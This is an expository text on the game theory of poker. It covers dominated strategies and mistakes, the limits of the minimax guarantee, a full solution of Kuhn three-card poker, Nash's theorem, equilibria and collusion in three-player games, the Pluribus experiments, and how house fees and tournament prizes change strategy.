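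Betting too little is another mistake. Suppose Ann may bet up to 100 into the pot of 100 and bets 50. Ferguson and Ferguson, drawing on unpublished work by W. H. Cutler, show that Bob can call this bet with any probability from 2/3 to 1 and still be playing optimally, so he takes no risk by calling five times in six. Ann's winning hands then earn about 142 on average instead of the 150 they would earn with a full bet, and her bluffs lose 25 on average instead of breaking even.

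Whether it matters which hands Ann bluffs with depends on what they are worth when she checks. In von Neumann's model of poker, each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1, and a player who checks goes straight to a showdown. With antes of 1 and a bet of 2, the first player should bluff with hands below 1/9. A bluff with any weak hand collects 2/9 of a chip on average, but a hand of 0.4 collects 0.8 when checked, so bluffing with it is a mistake. In Borel's version, a player who does not bet gives up the pot. All weak hands are then worth nothing unless the player bets, so against sound play it doesn't matter which of them the player bluffs with.

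Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, defines a mistake differently. He separates strategies that include a clearly bad action from those that contain only reasonable actions in the wrong proportions, and calls a pure strategy a mistake if every equilibrium plays it with probability zero. In the one-bet game, checking a winner is also a mistake under this definition, but "always bluff" and "never bluff" are not, since Ann's equilibrium strategy mixes those two. The definitions agree here because, in a finite two-player zero-sum game, a pure strategy that no equilibrium uses always earns less than the value against some optimal strategy of the opponent.

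A strategy can pass both tests and still be a poor choice. Ganzfried adds a fourth throw to rock-paper-scissors that does as well as rock against the three usual throws but worse than rock when the opponent also uses the fourth throw. A sound opponent never uses it, so in one equilibrium the first player throws it in place of rock, and doing so does not count as a mistake. Ganzfried defines a "strong mistake" to exclude strategies like this one.

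### What the guarantee depends on

Each of the following conditions does some work in the argument, and the guarantee weakens or fails without it.

The proof works for two players because whatever is best for Bob is worst for Ann. If Carol joins the game, Bob's gains may come from her instead, and the second step of the proof fails.

In a zero-sum game the safe strategy and the equilibrium strategy are the same, but they differ when the sponsor pays Ann for successful bluffs. Bob's equilibrium strategy is then to call two thirds of the time, which still brings him 25. However, Ann can stop bluffing without losing anything, and his average then drops to about 17. He could keep his floor of 25 by calling half the time, but that is no longer an equilibrium strategy. A house fee on each pot also makes a game non-zero-sum.

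Small errors in the probabilities do limited damage. If Bob calls 45% of the time, his worst-case result falls from 25 to 22.5. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, treat the worst-case result of a near-equilibrium strategy as the minimum its player should protect.

**A private random device.** Von Neumann imagined each player drawing a numbered ticket from an urn. Bob can tell Ann what is in the urn, but he must not let her see the ticket he draws. If he tosses his coin before she acts and she glimpses the result, she bluffs with every losing hand when the coin means "fold" and with none when it means "call". Either way, he collects 0 instead of 25.

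The guarantee assumes that a player's cards stay hidden. Ferguson and Ferguson mention players who give away their hands through nervousness or hesitation, and a California casino where someone spied on the cards through a hole in the ceiling. If Bob knows when Ann is bluffing, he calls all her bluffs and folds to all her winning hands, so her equilibrium betting earns her 25 chips a deal instead of 75. She would earn 50 if she stopped bluffing, but she has no reason to change if she doesn't know about the leak.

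**Averages over many deals.** Before proving his theorem, von Neumann replaced each deal's actual results with their expected values, so the guarantee is about averages. With a standard deviation of 97 chips a deal, Bob's average will typically be about 10 chips away from 25 over 100 deals, and about 1 chip away over 10,000 deals. The guarantee also treats every chip as equally important. Siegfried writes that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that how much a sum of money is worth to a person depends on how much they already have. A player who could be ruined by one bad night may reasonably care about more than the average.

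**Alternating seats.** The value of a game need not be zero. In the one-bet game, Bob loses 25 chips a deal however well he plays, counting the 50 he put in. Which seat is better depends on the rules. With pot-sized bets, the first player wins a ninth of an ante per deal on average in von Neumann's model, and the second player wins a quarter of an ante in Borel's.

At a real table, Goykhman notes, the players take turns in each seat, so the advantages cancel. The general reason, given by Karlin and Peres, is that a zero-sum game that treats both players alike must have a value of zero. If one player could guarantee a profit, the other could guarantee the same profit with the same strategy, and they cannot both win. If Bob bets in one deal and calls in the next, and plays his equilibrium strategy in each seat, the least he can expect to win over the two deals is exactly zero.

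## Three-card poker solved in full

In the one-bet game, only Ann could bet, and Bob never held a hand that beat her value bets. In Kuhn's three-card game, either player can bet, bluff or call, and either can hold the winning card. The game is still small enough that one can solve it on paper and check the guarantee deal by deal.

The ante and the bet are one chip each, as before, and all results below are net winnings.

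### Removing the bad choices

Most of Ann's 27 pure strategies and Bob's 64 include a dominated choice, meaning one that is sometimes worse than an alternative and never better. A player can drop dominated choices without lowering the average payoff they can guarantee.

Neither player should call with the 1, which loses every showdown, or fold the 3, which wins every showdown. If Ann checks and Bob has the 3, he should bet, since betting wins at least the one chip that checking would. Ganzfried points out that this reasoning does not apply to Ann's 3 at the start of the hand. If she checks it, Bob may bet with a card he would have folded to her bet.

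Once these choices are gone, betting the 2 is pointless too, because the other player folds the 1 and calls with the 3. The bet never wins an extra chip and sometimes loses one. If Ann is willing to risk a second chip on the 2, she does better to check and then call. She still loses two chips to the 3, but she gives Bob a chance to bluff with the 1.

Ann now has eight pure strategies and Bob has four. They are made up of five decisions:

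- whether Ann opens with a bet when she has the 1
- whether Ann opens with a bet when she has the 3
- whether Ann calls with the 2 after she checks and Bob bets
- whether Bob bluffs with the 1 after Ann checks
- whether Bob calls with the 2 after Ann bets

Dropping a choice that is only sometimes worse can eliminate an equilibrium that uses it, so Kuhn also showed that none had been lost. For example, if Ann checks the 1 and then calls, she loses two chips instead of one whenever Bob has the 3, because he always bets it under his optimal strategy. Her average result falls below the value of the game, so no equilibrium includes this plan.

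Avoiding dominated choices helps considerably in three-card poker. Ganzfried describes a tournament between three equilibrium strategies and three cruder ones. A player that avoided every dominated choice and otherwise acted at random did better than one that avoided only the obvious ones, which in turn did better than one that acted entirely at random. The equilibrium strategies beat all three. The shortcut depends on having only three cards, because with four or more, the first round of elimination removes only the obvious mistakes with the best and worst cards, and the second round removes nothing.

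### Five probabilities

Let Ann bet the 1 with probability x, call with the 2 with probability y, and bet the 3 with probability z. Let Bob bluff with the 1 with probability r and call with the 2 with probability c. Loriente and Diez (2023), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Kuhn Poker*, average over the six possible deals and write Ann's expected winnings as

u = 1/6 × [x(1 − 3c) + y(3r − 1) + z(c − r) − r].

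Each of the first three terms is what Ann gains or loses by taking an action more often. If Bob sets c = 1/3 and r = 1/3, all three are zero, and Ann averages −r/6 = −1/18 whatever x, y and z are.

The same expression, regrouped around Bob's choices, is

u = 1/6 × [c(z − 3x) + r(3y − z − 1) + x − y].

Ann can cancel both of Bob's terms by setting z = 3x and y = x + 1/3, which leaves (x − y)/6, again equal to −1/18. She can therefore secure −1/18, and Bob can prevent her from getting more, so the value of the game is −1/18. Since the probability z cannot exceed 1, x can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

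| Card | Ann's first action | Ann facing a bet after she checks | Bob after a check | Bob facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bets with probability x | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| 2 | checks | calls with probability x + 1/3 | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| 3 | bets with probability 3x | calls | bets | calls |

Kuhn proved from the structure of the payoff table that there are no other equilibria, and Loriente and Diez confirm this by brute force. They let each of the five decisions be "never", "always" or "sometimes", which gives 243 combinations, and rule out 240. The remaining three are the two ends of Ann's range and everything in between.

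These probabilities agree with the formulas for the one-bet game. With a pot of two chips and a bet of one, a quarter of bets should be bluffs, and a bluff should be called two thirds of the time. Ann bets the 3 three times as often as the 1, and Bob bets every 3 and a third of his 1s. When Ann bluffs, Bob is equally likely to hold the 2 or the 3. He calls with every 3 and a third of his 2s, or two thirds of the time overall.

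Ann's calls add up to two thirds as well, which explains why y rises with x. The more often she opens with a bet on the 3, the less often she checks it, so she has to call more often with the 2.

Bob could also choose a complete plan before the deal, such as the earlier cautious manual (never bluff with the 1, never call with the 2) or the bold one (always do both). Kuhn found that Bob plays optimally if he picks the cautious manual two times in three and the bold one otherwise. He also plays optimally if he picks with equal odds among the cautious manual, one that only bluffs and one that only calls. With either mixture, he bluffs with the 1 a third of the time and calls with the 2 a third of the time. For Ann, Kuhn listed twelve basic mixtures, all of which reduce to the single line of strategies described by x.

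### Checking the guarantee card by card

Suppose Bob announces that he will bluff with a third of his 1s and call with a third of his 2s. Ann can then work out the value of each of her options.

| Ann holds | What she does | Average if Bob has the lower of the other two cards | Average if he has the higher | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bets | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | checks, then folds | −1 | −1 | −1 |
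| 1 | checks, then calls | −1 | −2 | −3/2 |
| 2 | bets | +1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 2 | checks, then folds | +1/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 2 | checks, then calls | +4/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| 3 | bets | +1 | +4/3 | +7/6 |
| 3 | checks, then calls | +4/3 | +1 | +7/6 |
| 3 | checks, then folds | +1/3 | +1 | +2/3 |

In the first row, Ann bluffs with the 1. If Bob has the 2, he folds two times in three, which wins her one chip, and calls one time in three, which loses her two, so she breaks even. If he has the 3, he calls and she loses two chips. Her average is −1, the same as if she gave up her ante. Against Bob's announced strategy, she therefore gets the same result whether she bluffs with every 1 or never bluffs. *Sandbagging in One-Card Poker* (Miao, 2014) works through a similar check by hand, and the software in *Kuhn Poker Description* finds the same three best figures of −1, −1/3 and 7/6.

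The three cards are equally likely, so Ann's best average is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) / 3 = −1/18.

Ann can lose more than 1/18 of a chip per deal by making what Ferguson and Ferguson call mistakes. Betting the 2 is one, because it averages −1/2 instead of −1/3. If she bets every 2, she loses 1/9 of a chip per deal. Calling with the 1 and folding the 3 are also mistakes, and each costs her an average of half a chip when she holds the card. Bluffing too often or too rarely is not a mistake in this sense.

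### What happens when Bob gets it wrong

Bob's guarantee depends on both of his probabilities. In each row below, he changes one and keeps the other at 1/3, and Ann knows his strategy.

| Bob's strategy | Ann's best reply | Ann's average per deal | Bob's loss from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| equilibrium | any plan without a mistake | −1/18 | 0 |
| never calls with the 2 | bets every 1, checks every 3 | +1/9 | 1/6 |
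| always calls with the 2 | checks every 1, bets every 3 | +1/18 | 1/9 |
| never bluffs with the 1 | folds the 2 to a bet, bets every 3 | +1/18 | 1/9 |
| always bluffs with the 1 | calls with every 2, checks every 3 | +1/6 | 2/9 |

If Bob never calls with the 2, Ann's bluffs with the 1 win the pot whenever he holds the 2, which raises her average with the 1 from −1 to −1/2. She also stops betting the 3, since Bob would fold either card he could hold. If Bob always calls with the 2, she stops bluffing and bets every 3, which raises her average with the 3 from 7/6 to 3/2.

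Calling ten percentage points too rarely costs Bob up to 1/20 of a chip per deal, while calling ten points too often costs him at most 1/60. When he folds the 2 to a bluff, he loses one chip instead of winning two, a difference of three. When he calls against a 3, he loses two chips instead of one. A player who is unsure of the right frequency in this game should therefore lean towards calling.

Bob's possible strategies form a square, with his bluffing probability along one side and his calling probability along the other. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, divide the square into six regions, each with a different pure strategy as Ann's best reply. The lines between the regions all meet where both probabilities are 1/3. At that point Ann's eight strategies all do equally well, and at any other point at least one of them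 earns her more than it does there.

Loriente and Diez conclude from this kind of sensitivity that the equilibrium is "fragile to little shocks". In their example, Ann plays at the top of her range (x = 1/3) but bluffs with the 1 and calls with the 2 too often, by the same small amount. Bob's best reply then jumps to never bluffing and always calling, but switching gains him little. If Ann overshoots by six percentage points, Bob's best reply earns him an extra 0.03 of a chip per deal, while his equilibrium strategy earns him nothing extra.

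Large errors lose much more, and too much caution can lose as much as recklessness. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses this game to test a poker program against deliberately flawed opponents. One is a "nit", who bets and calls only with the 3. Another is a "maniac", who bets every 1 and every 3 when possible and calls with every 2. By the payoff formula, an opponent who knows their strategies can win the same amount from each, 1/3 of a chip per deal when the flawed player acts first and 1/6 when that player acts second. But neither makes any of the dominated choices, so an equilibrium player wins no more from them than from another equilibrium player.

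### Passing with the best card

Kuhn drew attention to two features of the solution, bluffing with the 1 and "underbidding", his word for passing with the 3. Poker players call underbidding trapping or slow-playing, and *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) uses the same terms. Ann may underbid as often as she likes. At x = 1/3 she bets every 3 and a third of her 1s. At x = 0 she never opens with a bet, checking every 3 in the hope that Bob will bet, and she calls with a third of her 2s. Her guarantee is −1/18 in both cases.

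She cannot choose the two frequencies independently, though. *Kuhn Poker Description* considers a naive first player who assumes she should always bet the highest card and never the lowest. Bob then knows that every bet is a 3, so he folds every 2. Even with her best calling frequency, Ann loses 1/9 of a chip per deal on average, twice what she loses under optimal play. Never bluffing is safe for her only if she also never bets the 3.

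Kuhn thought Ann's disadvantage was "plausibly imputable" to having to take the initiative, and contrasted it with a game of von Neumann's in which the initiative seems to help. Loriente and Diez attribute her disadvantage to information, since Bob sees what Ann does before he acts. Information cannot be the whole explanation, because if Ann plays x = 0, she checks every card and Bob learns nothing from it, yet he still wins 1/18.

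Bob's advantage is that he has the last chance to bet. Ann's own option to bet is worth nothing as long as Bob has his. Without it she would still lose 1/18, because x = 0 is already one of her optimal strategies. If instead Bob could not bet after a check, Ann would be the only possible bettor, and by symmetry she would win 1/18.

Allowing raises does not help her either. Miao adds a raise of one chip, so that a player can lose up to three chips, and finds the same value. Only a player holding the 3 calls a raise, and the pack has just one 3, so a raise made with the 3 is never called.

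### Changing the size of the bet

Kuhn also solved the game for any ante a and any bet b. Bob's bluffing probability becomes b/(2a + b), the formula from the one-bet game with a pot of 2a, until the bet reaches twice the ante. Everything else changes character on either side of b = a. With an ante of one chip:

| Bet | Ann bluffs with the 1 | Ann bets the 3 | Ann calls with the 2 | Bob bluffs with the 1 | Bob calls with the 2 | Ann's average |
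|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/5 | always | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | −1/60 |
| 1 | 0 to 1/3 | 3 times as often as the 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/18 |
| 3/2 | never | never | 1/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 to 3/7 | −1/28 |
| 2 | never | never | never | 0 to 1/2 | no more often than he bluffs | 0 |

For bets below the ante, Ann's only optimal strategy is to always bet the 3 and bluff exactly as often as Bob does. For bets between one and two antes, she never bets the 3 and never bluffs.

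The switch happens because Ann's 3 can win an extra bet in two ways. She can bet and hope that Bob calls with the 2, or check and hope that he bluffs with the 1. As the bet grows, Bob bluffs more often and calls less often, since fewer calls are enough to deter Ann's bluffs. Betting the 3 is better only while he calls more often than he bluffs. Once Ann stops betting the 3, any bet she made would be a bluff, so she has to stop bluffing too.

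When the bet equals the ante, Bob calls and bluffs equally often, so Ann can either bet or check a king. This explains why the game has so many solutions, which Kuhn found noteworthy because he had modelled it on real poker without considering its solutions. He had picked the only bet size below two antes at which Ann has more than one optimal strategy. Bob's advantage is also greatest at this size.

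When the bet is two antes, the advantage disappears. Suppose Ann checks everything and folds every 2. If Bob bluffs with the 1, he wins the two antes when she has the 2 and loses two chips when she has the 3, so he breaks even. Any larger bluff loses money. Without profitable bluffs he can't induce the 2 to call, and his bets with the 3 win nothing beyond the ante. Neither player needs to randomise any more. Ann never bets, and she calls only with the 3. Bob bets only with the 3. In the one-bet game, the bettor could always gain by betting more, because the caller never had a winning hand. Here a player who checks may hold the 3, which limits the size of a profitable bluff.

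## Nash's theorem and games with three or more players

Most poker tables seat more than two players, but von Neumann's guarantee applies only to two-player games. John Nash, then a doctoral student at Princeton, proved that larger games also have equilibria. An equilibrium strategy protects its player much less in those games, including multiplayer poker.

### An equilibrium in every finite game

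Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with a finite number of players, each with a finite number of pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in pure or mixed strategies. His proof matches each combination of strategies with all the combinations of best responses to it, then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some combination is a best response to itself. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a simpler proof based on a rule for adjusting strategies.

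Start with any combination of mixed strategies, one per player.

1. For each player and each pure strategy, work out how much more the player would earn by switching to it while the others stay put. This is the gain. If the switch would earn nothing extra, the gain is zero.
2. Add each gain to the probability that the player currently gives to that pure strategy.
3. Divide the results by one plus the sum of the player's gains, so that the probabilities add up to one again.

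If a player uses a pure strategy with probability p and its gain is g, the new probability is (p + g)/(1 + G), where G is the sum of that player's gains.

Suppose that in the one-bet game, with a pot and bet of 100, Ann bluffs with every losing hand and Bob calls half the time. Bob earns 0.25 of a pot on average. Always calling would earn him 0.5 of a pot and always folding would earn him nothing, so calling has a gain of 0.25 and folding has a gain of zero. His new calling probability is (0.5 + 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6.

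Ann stays where she is on this step, because bluffing and not bluffing both earn her 0.75 when Bob calls half the time. On the next step both of them move. Bob now calls 60% of the time, so not bluffing would earn Ann 0.8 instead of 0.7, and the rule cuts her bluffing probability from 1 to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Bob's calling probability rises to two thirds. (Counting in chips would make the steps much larger, but the proof works with any unit.)

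Nash then applied a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer about continuous rules, in which a small change in the starting point makes only a small change in the result. If such a rule sends every point of a solid region, such as a filled square, to a point in the same region, at least one point stays where it is. In one dimension, this means that a curve drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge must touch the diagonal. In the one-bet game the region is a square, with Ann's bluffing probability along one side and Bob's calling probability along the other. Games with more strategies and players have regions of more dimensions.

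A fixed point, which these steps leave unchanged, must be an equilibrium. Of the pure strategies a player is using, at least one earns no more than the player's average, since they can't all be above average. That strategy has a gain of zero, so step 2 adds nothing to its probability. If any other strategy had a positive gain, step 3 would shrink the zero-gain strategy's probability, and the point would move. So every gain at a fixed point is zero, and no player can earn more by switching to any pure strategy or mixture of them. In the one-bet game, the fixed point is the equilibrium found earlier from the indifference conditions.

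The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but not how to reach it. Repeating the rule does not lead there, even in the one-bet game. Very close to the equilibrium, each step moves Ann and Bob's strategies about 3% further away from it, in a spiral.

### What the theorem adds and what it leaves out

Von Neumann's theorem applies only to games with two players whose results add up to zero. Nash's applies to any finite number of players and any payoffs, so it covers a full poker table or a game in which a sponsor pays for successful bluffs. Nash noted that the two theorems are equivalent for two-player zero-sum games, so von Neumann's is a special case of his.

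In the introduction to his 1951 paper, Nash remarks that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are all the pairs of opposing "good strategies", meaning strategies that secure the value of the game. Any of Ann's good strategies therefore forms an equilibrium with any of Bob's, a property Nash called interchangeability.

Even in these games, a strategy can do as well as any other against an equilibrium strategy without being part of any equilibrium, as "always bluff" does in the one-bet game. Nash called a game strongly solvable if this cannot happen, and observed that a two-player zero-sum game is strongly solvable only if it has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

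One of Nash's small examples has none of these properties. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose the left or right door without seeing the other's choice. Each wins 1 if they choose the same door and loses 10 if they don't. There are three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both toss a fair coin. The first two are worth 1 to each player and the third is worth −4.5, so the game has no single value. If Ann chooses left from the first equilibrium and Bob chooses right from the second, they each lose 10, although both are playing equilibrium strategies. The most either player can guarantee is −4.5, by tossing a coin.

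The door game is not zero-sum, but adding a third player can make it so. Suppose Carol pays out 2 whenever the doors match and collects 20 whenever they don't. The three results now add up to zero, and because Carol makes no decisions, Ann and Bob's problem has not changed. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018), in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, point out that a dummy player like this can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. The zero-sum condition therefore does not give three-player games the guarantees it gives two-player games.

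The guarantee can fail even when Carol is not a dummy. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a voting game that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to make the same point. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, nobody wins anything. Otherwise the two in the majority win 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. The rules treat everyone alike, so a fair share is zero, which any player could secure on average in a symmetric two-player zero-sum game. Here "everyone chooses 0" is an equilibrium, but a player who follows it loses 1 every time if the others both choose 1. A player who tosses a coin loses 1/2 on average if the other two always make the same choice as each other, and no other fixed strategy has a better worst case.

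### Poker against two opponents at once

*A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*, by Nash and Lloyd Shapley, makes the same comparison in a game with bluffing. Ann, Bob and Carol each pay an ante and draw one card from a very large pack of half high cards and half low cards. Each in turn may bet a fixed amount or pass. After a bet, the other two may call or fold. The best hand among the players who bet or called takes the pot, and equal hands split it. If nobody bets, everyone takes the ante back.

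When the bet equals the ante, the game has one equilibrium:

- Ann opens with 31% of her high cards and never with a low one.
- Bob, if Ann passes, bets 83% of his high cards and bluffs with 4% of his low ones.
- Carol, if both pass, bets every high card and bluffs with 64% of her low ones.
- All three call with every high card and fold every low one.

Carol bluffs most because the only players who can act after her are the two who have already passed. She is also the only one who can end the deal at no cost by passing.

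Nash and Shapley then worked out what each player could secure if the other two formed a coalition. The partners agree on a joint plan before the deal but cannot see each other's cards. This makes the game two-sided and zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies. The figures below are in antes per deal.

| Player | Average at equilibrium | Most the player can secure against the other two |
|---|---|---|
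| Ann | −0.0735 | −1/12 (−0.083) |
| Bob | −0.048 | −5/88 (−0.057) |
| Carol | +0.1215 | +1/64 (+0.016) |

Every player can secure less than the equilibrium pays, and Carol's shortfall is by far the largest. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two columns would be identical and the secured amounts would add up to zero, but here they add up to about −0.12. No player is guaranteed any of the remaining 0.12 of an ante, and how the players divide it depends on how they treat one another. Even if the players take turns in each seat, one who uses the safest strategy in every seat can still lose about 0.04 of an ante per deal to two opponents who cooperate.

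Carol has a safer strategy than her equilibrium one. Suppose Ann opens with every high card and, when she passes, Bob bets his low cards and passes his high ones. If Carol plays her equilibrium strategy, she folds her low cards to Bob's bluffs and bluffs into his high cards when he passes. Her average falls from a gain of 0.1215 to a loss of 0.034. To protect herself, she must sometimes call with a low card, which she never does at equilibrium. One strategy with the best possible guarantee is to call Bob's bet with a quarter of her low cards and, after two passes, bluff with half of them.

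| Carol's strategy | Average if Ann and Bob play the equilibrium | Average if they combine against her |
|---|---|---|
| equilibrium | +0.1215 | −0.034 |
| safest | +0.079 | +0.016 |

So Carol has to choose between earning the most against independent opponents and protecting herself against a partnership, a choice that a player with one opponent never faces.

Nash and Shapley preferred the equilibrium as a solution because the customary ethics of poker rule out side payments and agreements before the game. But two players can hurt a third without agreeing on anything. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game with an equilibrium in which two players attack each other while a third relaxes. Either attacker could switch to attacking the third player without gaining or losing anything. If both happen to switch,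 the third player, who had no reason to defend, loses heavily.

Nash and Shapley's game has a range of equilibria when the ante is about 1.04 times the bet. Bob earns the same throughout the range, but his choice within it moves Ann's average between −0.0755 and −0.0826 and Carol's in the opposite direction. For slightly larger antes, each player earns the same amount in all the known equilibria, but the strategies are no longer interchangeable. With three players, equilibria can therefore have interchangeable strategies without a single value, and vice versa. Once the ante is more than four times the bet, bluffing no longer serves a purpose, so every player can guarantee an average of zero by betting every card.

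### One player deciding who else wins

Three-player Kuhn poker is closer to the real game. It has four cards, numbered 1 to 4, an ante of one chip and a bet of one chip. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) found a large family of equilibria by studying the output of a computer search, then proved the pattern by hand. In these equilibria, Ann acts first and always checks. Bob can then bluff with the 1 or the 2, each with a probability of up to a quarter, and the higher of these two probabilities determines how the winnings are divided.

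| Bob's higher bluffing probability | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2/96 | −2/96 | +4/96 |
| 1/8 | −2.5/96 | −2/96 | +4.5/96 |
| 1/4 | −3/96 | −2/96 | +5/96 |

Bob can transfer up to 1/96 of a chip per deal from Ann to Carol by bluffing more, without changing his own result. Ann can't respond profitably, because she is already playing a best response. If Bob and Carol are friends, he can help her without making a play that looks unsound.

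In two-player poker, Bob is immune to Ann's bluffs on average. Here, Ann loses to a bluffer even though she and her opponents are all playing equilibrium strategies. She loses only about a hundredth of a chip, but that is 50% more than her usual loss.

A player can also lose more when the players' strategies come from different equilibria. Szafron and colleagues give an example in which Bob plays his part of one equilibrium and Carol plays hers from another, and Bob loses 3/96 of a chip instead of 2/96. He can avoid this by bluffing equally often with the 1 and the 2, but that protects him only if the others also choose strategies from the same family of equilibria.

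Such favours become more useful when players take turns in each seat. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) studies a shortened game in which the last player can move profit between the other two without leaving equilibrium. Two allies can therefore help each other whenever one of them sits last. The outsider sits last a third of the time and can then decide how to treat the allies. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) notes that poker rules ban explicit collusion, but players can still signal to each other within the rules and keep their winnings separate. The full street game has three different equilibria at some pot sizes, and the paper suggests that for professionals who play against several opponents, GTO play "may not be as relevant as they think".

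Larger decks complicate the problem further. *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards* (2018) finds as many as 24 equilibria for some pot sizes. It also finds bets that are bluffs against one opponent and value bets against the other, which is impossible in two-player poker.

Equilibria are also harder to compute with three players. Against one opponent, Ann's payoff from each plan is a weighted sum of that opponent's probabilities, so finding her safest strategy is a linear programme. With two opponents, her payoff depends on products of Bob's and Carol's probabilities, so the problem is no longer linear. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, reports that an earlier method could not solve full three-player Kuhn poker in 24 hours, although each player has only 16 information sets.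 He cut the time to under 17 seconds by proving limits on the size of some of the unknowns. Nash predicted in 1951 that analysing a game much more complex than his own three-player poker "might only be feasible using approximate computational methods".

### Beating professionals without a guarantee

Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a full-size form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, a method that has not been proven to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm also doubted that playing an equilibrium would be wise, because if six players each computed one separately, their combined strategies might not form an equilibrium. They therefore aimed only to beat strong human players consistently.

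Pluribus played against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. In one experiment, five professionals at a time played against one copy of the program over 10,000 hands. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies.

| Experiment | Program's winnings per 100 hands, in big blinds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| five professionals, one Pluribus | 4.8 | 2.5 |
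| one professional, five copies of Pluribus | 3.2 | 1.5 |

The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets in hold'em. After a statistical correction that removes much of the luck, both results are about two standard errors above zero. Brown and Sandholm describe 4.8 as a very high win rate against such opponents.

Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not adjust to its opponents' habits, so it was exposed to the danger that the theory describes. But that danger did not arise in the experiments. The professionals played under aliases, did not know who else was taking part, and each earned more by doing well individually. The copies of Pluribus could not deliberately cooperate either. The results show that the program is very strong against opponents playing for themselves, but not how much it would lose to two professionals working together.

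Exact equilibria are known for three-player Kuhn poker. Ganzfried and colleagues entered one of the more robust equilibrium strategies against ten programs that students had written for a class project. It finished first, winning about 281,000 chips to the runner-up's 254,000. The weakest program lost 956,000, so much of the ranking depended on which programs profited most from poor play.

### Why it may work anyway

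MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for results like these. Suppose a game with several players consisted of separate two-player games, one between each pair, and each player's winnings were the sum of the results. Suppose too that an equilibrium of the whole game were close to an equilibrium of each pair's game. A player would then have roughly the two-player guarantee against each opponent, and the opponents could do little extra damage by acting together. They prove that in a game close to this form, the result of an equilibrium strategy can fall only a limited amount below what is expected.

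Real poker does not split up exactly like this, since three players can compete for the same pot. MacQueen and Wright asked whether the part of the game that good players use comes close. They trained strategies from many random starting points for a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. Among these strategies, the game was almost a sum of two-player games. When they matched strategies from separate training runs, the worst losses averaged about two fifths of what the theory allowed.

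MacQueen and Wright conjecture that the same is true of full-size hold'em, but the evidence is indirect because hold'em is too large for their test. The limit they measured also applies only to opponents trained in the same way, and does not cover players who team up to do harm.

Ge and colleagues study whether a large pool of opponents can protect a player. They prove that in some games no strategy secures a fair share, even if all the opponents must play the same strategy, as long as they can tailor it against the player. But a player who joins random tables at a large casino or website meets a mixture of people who are not reacting to that player in particular. Facing two opponents drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 is almost the same as facing two who both play the pool's average strategy. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the player's average payoff differs by at most 0.002. The player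 can then learn what the pool does and secure at least a fair share in the long run. Unlike a two-player equilibrium strategy, this protection requires watching the opponents and adapting to them.

### House fees and tournament prizes

A two-player game can also lose its guarantee if money leaves the table. Casinos and poker websites usually charge a fee called the rake, which *Poker Cash Game* (2015) models as a fixed share of every pot. In this model, the house earns more when pots are larger. Like the dummy player in the door game, the house makes no decisions, but its income depends on what Ann and Bob do.

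A flat charge per deal would not affect strategy, because it is the same however the players act, but a percentage of the pot does. Suppose the house takes 5% of the final pot in the one-bet game, not counting a bet that nobody calls. Ann's bluff now wins 95 when Bob folds and still loses 100 when he calls, so Bob needs to call only 95 times in 195, or 48.7% of the time. Bob's call wins 185 against a bluff, instead of 200, so Ann can bluff slightly more, with 54% of her losing hands.

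| Bob's calling probability | Bob collects if Ann always bluffs | Bob collects if Ann never bluffs | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.7% (equilibrium) | 20.7 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| 51.4% (safest) | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |

Bob's equilibrium strategy earns him 21.8 chips if Ann also plays the equilibrium, but she can cut that to 20.7 at no cost to herself by bluffing with every losing hand. Bob's loss goes to the house, because more bluffs and calls make larger pots. With a 5% fee, the equilibrium strategy is thus no longer the same as the safe one, though the difference is only about one chip in a pot of 100. The fee has a more serious effect when players alternate seats. Two players who both play the equilibrium no longer break even, and each loses about 4.4 chips per deal to the house.

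In a tournament, chips are worth only the prizes they help to win. Suppose three equally skilled players remain with equal chips and the tournament pays two equal prizes and nothing for third place. Each player has a two-thirds chance of a prize. Ann bets all her chips, Carol folds, and Bob has to decide whether to call. If he calls and loses, he is out. If he wins, Ann is out and he is certain of a prize. If we ignore the few chips already in the pot, folding keeps his chance at two-thirds, so he should call only if he expects to win at least two times in three. If the players were playing just for chips, he would need to win only half the time.

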